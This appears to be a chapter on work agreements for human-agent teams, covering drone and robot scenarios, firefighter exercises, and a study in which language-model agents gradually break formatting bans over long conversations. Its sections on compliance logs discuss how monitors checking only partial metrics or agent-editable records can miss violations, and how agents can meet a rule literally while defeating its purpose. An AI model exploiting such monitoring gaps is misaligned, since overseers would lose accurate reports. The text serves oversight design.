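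A machine in the air may not be able to do nothing. Suppose a drone is forbidden to fly after 18:00 or to land outside its base, and a headwind has left it three kilometres from base at 18:00. It will have to violate one of the bans. Neufeld's supervisor program would recommend the action that violates the rules least, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether flying late is worse than landing in a field.

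If there is time, an agent should choose an action that keeps both duties possible while it asks a person. Suppose the commander and the platoon leader had equal rank. UAV 3 could wait at the western edge of the zone, where it can see the truck for another 40 seconds, and ask the commander whether it may cross. The commander is the creditor of the ban, and the platoon leader has no authority to lift it. If no answer comes in that time, the drone should stay out, because the team may find the truck again later but can't undo a flight over the village.

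The drone should also tell the platoon leader at once that it has lost the truck and give the truck's last position and direction, just as it should give reasons when it objects to an order. Dam and colleagues propose that software could start the remedy automatically. In their design for programming teams, when an agent fails to keep a commitment, this triggers a new commitment, such as giving the task to another agent or passing it to a human reviewer. The same rule could send UAV 4 to the eastern side of the village as soon as UAV 3 reported that it would have to stop at the western edge.

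## Checking whether agreements are kept and whether they help

UAV 3 keeps its agreement if it stops at the edge of the no-fly zone, but the platoon may still lose the truck. A team therefore needs to check whether the agent keeps its agreements, whether they improve the team's work, and whether they leave the agent enough freedom to be useful.

### What to measure

For an obligation, compliance is the share of active duties that the agent fulfilled in time. If UGV 2 had to send the soldier 20 alerts, each within five seconds, and sent 18 of them in time, its compliance was 90%. A prohibition applies continuously, so the team should count the violations, time each one, and relate both measures to the number of hours it was in force.

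A record without violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. Suppose a drone is banned from a zone but enters it on a fraction *p* of its flights, independently each time. The chance of *n* flights without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 30 and *p* = 9.5%, this chance is still 5%, so 30 clean flights can't rule out a violation rate of nearly one in ten. Even 300 clean flights only lower that limit to about 1%. If a single violation could kill someone, the team can't observe enough flights to establish compliance. It would do better to block the prohibited action, or to test the drone in situations where a violation is more likely, such as when a target is just inside the zone.

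Measuring how an agreement affects team performance requires having the team do comparable tasks with and without it. The measure should be the outcome that the agreement was supposed to improve. For the notification duty, that is how often the soldier meets an armed person without warning, rather than how many alerts the vehicle sends.

To check whether an agent uses its freedom well, a team can record the route or plan a commander would have ordered, let the agent choose its own within the rules, and count how often the agent's choice turns out better. If it almost never does, the commander could order the plan instead and the team would lose little. The rules are too tight if they often force the agent into a worse plan than it would otherwise have chosen.

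Checking an agreement also requires knowing the reasons behind these numbers. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, which analyses a focus group, concludes that outcomes can help verify whether people have meaningful control over a robot, but that the reasons behind the outcomes determine how much control people have. For example, if a drone stayed out of the village because its battery was flat, this is not evidence that it follows the ban.

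### Two exercises with firefighters and robots

The disaster-response project TRADR tried out work agreements with firefighters from the port of Rotterdam in 2017. The June exercise took place at a fire brigade training site, where the firefighters set up a realistic scenario and gave feedback on the system (TRADR, 2017). The November exercise took place among the pipes, containers and tanks of an industrial training plant. The things the teams had to find included victims, fire, smoke and chemical leaks (TRADR, 2017).

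A typical team had a leader, two operators with ground robots and one operator with a drone. Their agreements covered communication and task allocation. Team members could use a settings window to accept or change an agreement during the mission. The developers revised the agreements after watching the exercise and talking to the firefighters.

Mioch and colleagues report that the system produced the adaptive robot behaviour they wanted and that they refined the framework based on the tests. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues describe discussions before and after the mission in which the firefighters agreed that a team needs explicit agreements about communication and tasks, and that these should include the robots. But the team leaders wanted different settings, depending on the mission, the task and their own preferences. This is good evidence that firefighters can use adjustable agreements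 and consider them worthwhile. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues report no comparison with teams that worked without agreements, so the exercises can't show whether the agreements made the searches faster or safer.

The November exercise did expose a serious problem with monitoring. The software was supposed to detect from speech, positions, photographs and sensor readings when somebody started or finished a task. None of these start and stop conditions triggered, so the team members had to update the task list by hand. The researchers later compared the list with recordings of two missions:

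| | Mission 9 | Following mission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and updates that the team entered by hand | 23% | 56% |
| Tasks and updates that the software would probably have entered, had it worked | 73% | 88% |

The firefighters said updating the list took too much attention away from their work. They wanted the software to update it, but warned that occasional errors in an automatic list could cause dangerous confusion.

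Suppose an agreement obliges a robot to notify the team leader whenever an operator finishes a task, but the robot learns about finished tasks only from a list that contains 23% of them. The robot will not report the other 77%. Its compliance record could still be perfect, because the obligation becomes active only for tasks the robot knows are finished.

Spoken messages, which also supplied information for the working agreements, were no more reliable. The researchers call the results of speech processing "disappointing". They had little earlier data to train on, and instead of using the proposed phrases, the firefighters improvised in a language they didn't speak fluently. A team that writes an agreement around a spoken command should test it with people who are tired, busy and not choosing their words carefully.

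### What firefighters expected from adjustable agreements

*Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021), a Radboud University thesis, reports what people thought of three specific agreements. It draws on interviews, a focus group, workshops and an online survey, which together involved 11 experts in human-agent teaming and 13 professional firefighters.

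In her scenario, a firefighter is sealing leaking barrels of flammable liquid near a fire while a software agent monitors the wind. If the wind turns and puts the firefighter in danger, the agent sends a warning to a tablet. Before the mission, the firefighter decides whether the team leader also gets the warning, whether it contains information or advice, and whether the agent may send a robot to take over the task.

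Eight experts and four firefighters worked through the scenario in the survey. Nine of the 12 kept the three agreements as Leijnse had set them. The other three, two experts and a firefighter, switched off the robot takeover, and one of them also chose information instead of advice. All 12 then rated the agreements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree):

| Agreement | "Good agreement": experts | "Good agreement": firefighters | "Contributes to trust": experts | "Contributes to trust": firefighters |
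|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the warning | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Information or advice | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Robot may take over | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

With only four firefighters, a single answer can move their average by up to 1.5 points, so the small differences mean little. The participants' reasons are more informative. Many doubted that a robot could do the work, and wanted a person to watch any robot that the agent sent. One firefighter recalled a chemical leak where somebody had to close several similar-looking valves that were close together. A robot would need to know exactly which ones to close, and might have only one chance to get it right.

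The firefighters also thought that the content of a warning should depend on the recipient's rank. The person at the barrels only needs to know that he must leave. The team leader needs the measurements behind the warning, and the commander needs advice about the whole operation. One firefighter worried that people at the barrels might panic if they received the commander's version. An agreement should therefore specify what each recipient is told as well as who gets a message.

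Leijnse concludes that warnings tailored through work agreements "likely improve team performance". The ratings support this only as a prediction. All survey participants worked through the scenario with agreements, and none had to seal a barrel while a real agent sent warnings.

*Revealing unexpected effects of rescue robots' team-membership in a virtual environment* describes an experiment in which people worked with a rescue robot in one of three settings, ranging from a tool to a team player. The researchers expected the team player to help, but performance seemed to be best with the tool, and the team player increased people's mental workload. The experiment didn't test work agreements, but these also give people settings to choose and messages to read, so their benefits may not outweigh the extra work.

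### A language model that kept reporting and broke a ban

A much larger test of compliance used agents that run on language models, though it involved no human teammates. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. Each model played an assistant that helps engineers find the cause of a fault in a web application. On the second turn (a turn is a user message and the model's reply), it read a policy with eight rules.

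Three of the rules required the model to begin every reply with a status label, end it with an audit mark, and include the incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, first-person words and the word "however". The user then kept asking the model to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 requested a long summary of the incident. A simple program searched the summary for violations, so the scores didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

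In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the model included the incident number every time. Nobody had tried to make it break the ban. The result is striking, but it concerns one prohibition and one requirement in one model. Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models, and they differ considerably. The table gives the share of summaries that followed a rule at turn 5 and at turn 25:

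| Model | Incident number | Audit mark | No bullet points | No blocks of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 73% → 20% | 100% → 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 93% |
| Nemotron 120B | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Gamage's claim that the type of rule determines whether models keep following it through a long conversation. Qwen usually omitted the required audit mark but almost always obeyed the ban on code blocks. Nemotron followed two of the requirements better late in the conversation than early on. Compliance with the three prohibitions missing from the table never fell below 87% in any of the four models. Gemma broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials. Bans probably fail when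 they oppose a strong habit, such as using bullet points in summaries.

For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a summary broke at least one of the eight rules. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial, while Kimi K2.5 did so in at most 20% of trials at any depth. This confirms that models vary a great deal, but it can't show whether prohibitions failed more often than requirements.

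In the experimental trials, the model also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text). Adding them cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 60% to 10%. In a second set of control trials, the model instead received 20 descriptions of similar length and structure that were unrelated to cloud operations. These accounted for none of the extra failures in Llama 3.3 70B and 38% of them in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. But Gamage ran this second set only on those two models and has no results for individual rules in either.

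The cause of the decline remains uncertain because the experiment can't separate two explanations. Gamage favors the explanation that the model pays less attention to a policy as more text accumulates after it. The model may instead be imitating its own earlier replies. Each incident number gives it an example to copy, but avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, and a single violation gives it an example of breaking the ban.

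Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen, and writes that this restores compliance, but no group of trials tested it. The suggested intervals are also too long, because they come from the point at which the models already break the ban in half their replies. Qwen's interval matches the trials without the extra tools. With those tools, Qwen was already breaking the ban 90% of the time at turn 5. Restating a rule is easy and may well help, but a team should do it much earlier and measure the effect. For a ban as easy to recognise as this one, a program that checks each reply before anyone sees it is a better solution.

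All eight rules concern formatting, and nobody knows whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken in the same way. Gamage names this as the next experiment. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so a team should repeat the test on the model it uses.

### What a compliance log has to record

At turn 13, Mistral included the incident number in every summary but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have reported perfect compliance.

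Averages can also hide a rule that a model often breaks. At turn 16, Mistral's average compliance was 98% across the three requirements and 87% across all eight rules. A busy supervisor would see no cause for alarm in either average, but the model was breaking one of the rules in two thirds of its summaries. A log should therefore give a separate result for each rule.

Compliance is harder to check for work agreements than for formatting, because fulfilling an obligation usually produces a message, while keeping a prohibition produces nothing. If the base commander receives only UAV 3's reports, the drone could send them all on time while violating the prohibition on flying over the village. Detecting the violation requires a record of the drone's position.

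| What to record | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applied | Each time the antecedent came true, and who or what detected it | The start and end of every period in which the ban applied |
| Evidence | The action, its time and, if the rule requires it, the receipt | The forbidden condition throughout the period, such as the drone's position every second |
| Missing data | Occasions that the agent failed to detect, found by an independent check | Gaps in the record, counted as unknown and not as compliance |
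| Near misses | Actions just before the deadline | Attempts that a guard or gate blocked |
| Context | The version of the rule and of the agent's software, and any excuse or cancellation | The same, with every occasion on which somebody lifted the ban |

The independent check matters because a vehicle can follow its reporting rule and still miss people. Suppose UGV 2 logs 18 detections and 18 alerts sent on time, which is 100% compliance. Someone then watches the video and counts 24 people who were armed or hiding. The vehicle broke no rule, since it must send alerts only about people it detects. But the soldier got warnings about only 18 of the 24, or 75%. The team needs a better detector, and a stricter reporting rule wouldn't help.

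The record for a ban can also be incomplete. If UAV 3's position is missing for 40 minutes of a 12-hour ban, the log can show compliance for at most 94% of the time. The log should also come from a source that the agent can't edit. A drone's own position record is convenient, but it will be wrong if the drone's positioning fails. A radar or a camera at the edge of the village would reveal the error.

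### Signs that an agreement is failing

When an agent can't observe the condition in its agreement, the log usually contains far fewer activations than people would expect. The November exercise in Rotterdam had no automatic activations for tasks. Before a mission, a team can test whether the agent detects the condition by staging it, for example by having an operator finish a task and checking whether the robot reacts. If people have to enter the condition by hand, the team should count how many entries they miss under pressure.

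When a rule is out of date, people keep lifting it or finding ways around it. If the commander grants nine of every ten requests to cross the village, the boundary or the ban itself probably no longer fits the mission. A rule may also be out of date if its creditor has left the team or the agent's software has been updated since the rule was last tested. Each agreement should have a review date, even if nobody has complained.

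An agent can comply with a rule literally while defeating its purpose, which is hard to notice because the compliance figures look excellent. Firefighters from Enschede in Leijnse's study said that a change of wind matters little to someone working between buildings, so a warning about it only distracts him. They expected people to stop trusting and using a system that kept sending such warnings. A written warning may also reach a firefighter who needs both hands for the leak and can't look at a tablet. In both cases, the agent has fulfilled its duty to notify. Signs of this problem are messages that people dismiss unread and alerts that don't change what anyone does.

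People may also stop checking. The essay *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming* applies a model by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which organizations drift towards danger because everyone tries to save effort. For example, an operator skips a required check because the last 50 results were right, or lets the agent handle more and more before it has to ask. The team stops following the agreement without anyone deciding to change it. Early signs are that reviews take less and less time and that nobody opens the logs.

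Spot checks often miss rare violations. If five of 1,000 records contain a violation and a supervisor reads a random 5% of the records, the chance of missing all five is about 0.95⁵, or 77%. Software should therefore search every record for violations that it can recognise, and people should examine the doubtful cases. The team can also plant a harmless fake violation from time to time to test whether anyone is checking the records and reporting violations.

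### How far the evidence reaches

Research on human-agent teams in general has some of the same gaps. *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming* summarises a systematic review of 76 empirical studies by O'Neill, McNeese, Barron and Schelble (2022). All 76 used simulations, and three quarters simulated military or emergency work. The essay also reports that a 2025 review of 57 articles found a similar pattern, and that 77% of those articles studied one person with one agent. Findings from such pairs may not carry over to a fire crew with several operators and robots, where it can be unclear who owes a report to whom.

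Simulations are useful because researchers can repeat a situation exactly and let people make dangerous mistakes safely. Van der Vecht's comparison of obedient and independent firefighters would be hard to run with real fires. But a simulation can easily make agreements look more reliable than they are. The software tracks exactly where everyone is and when each task ends, so a rule's condition can trigger correctly every time. In the Rotterdam exercises, which were also staged but used real robots and working firefighters, the conditions didn't trigger and people didn't update the list.

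A convincing test would have crews search comparable buildings with and without agreements, in random order. The crews without agreements should get an equally long briefing, because time spent discussing the robot could help by itself. To test whether consent adds anything, a third group could work under the same rules without being able to refuse or change them.

The researchers should count missed victims and violations, measure search time and the crew's workload, and record how often the robot's own choices work better than the plan its operator would have ordered. The test should also last for weeks and include changes of crew and software. A crew that has just discussed its rules will probably remember them and read the log carefully for an afternoon, so a short exercise is unlikely to reveal outdated rules or people who have stopped checking the log.
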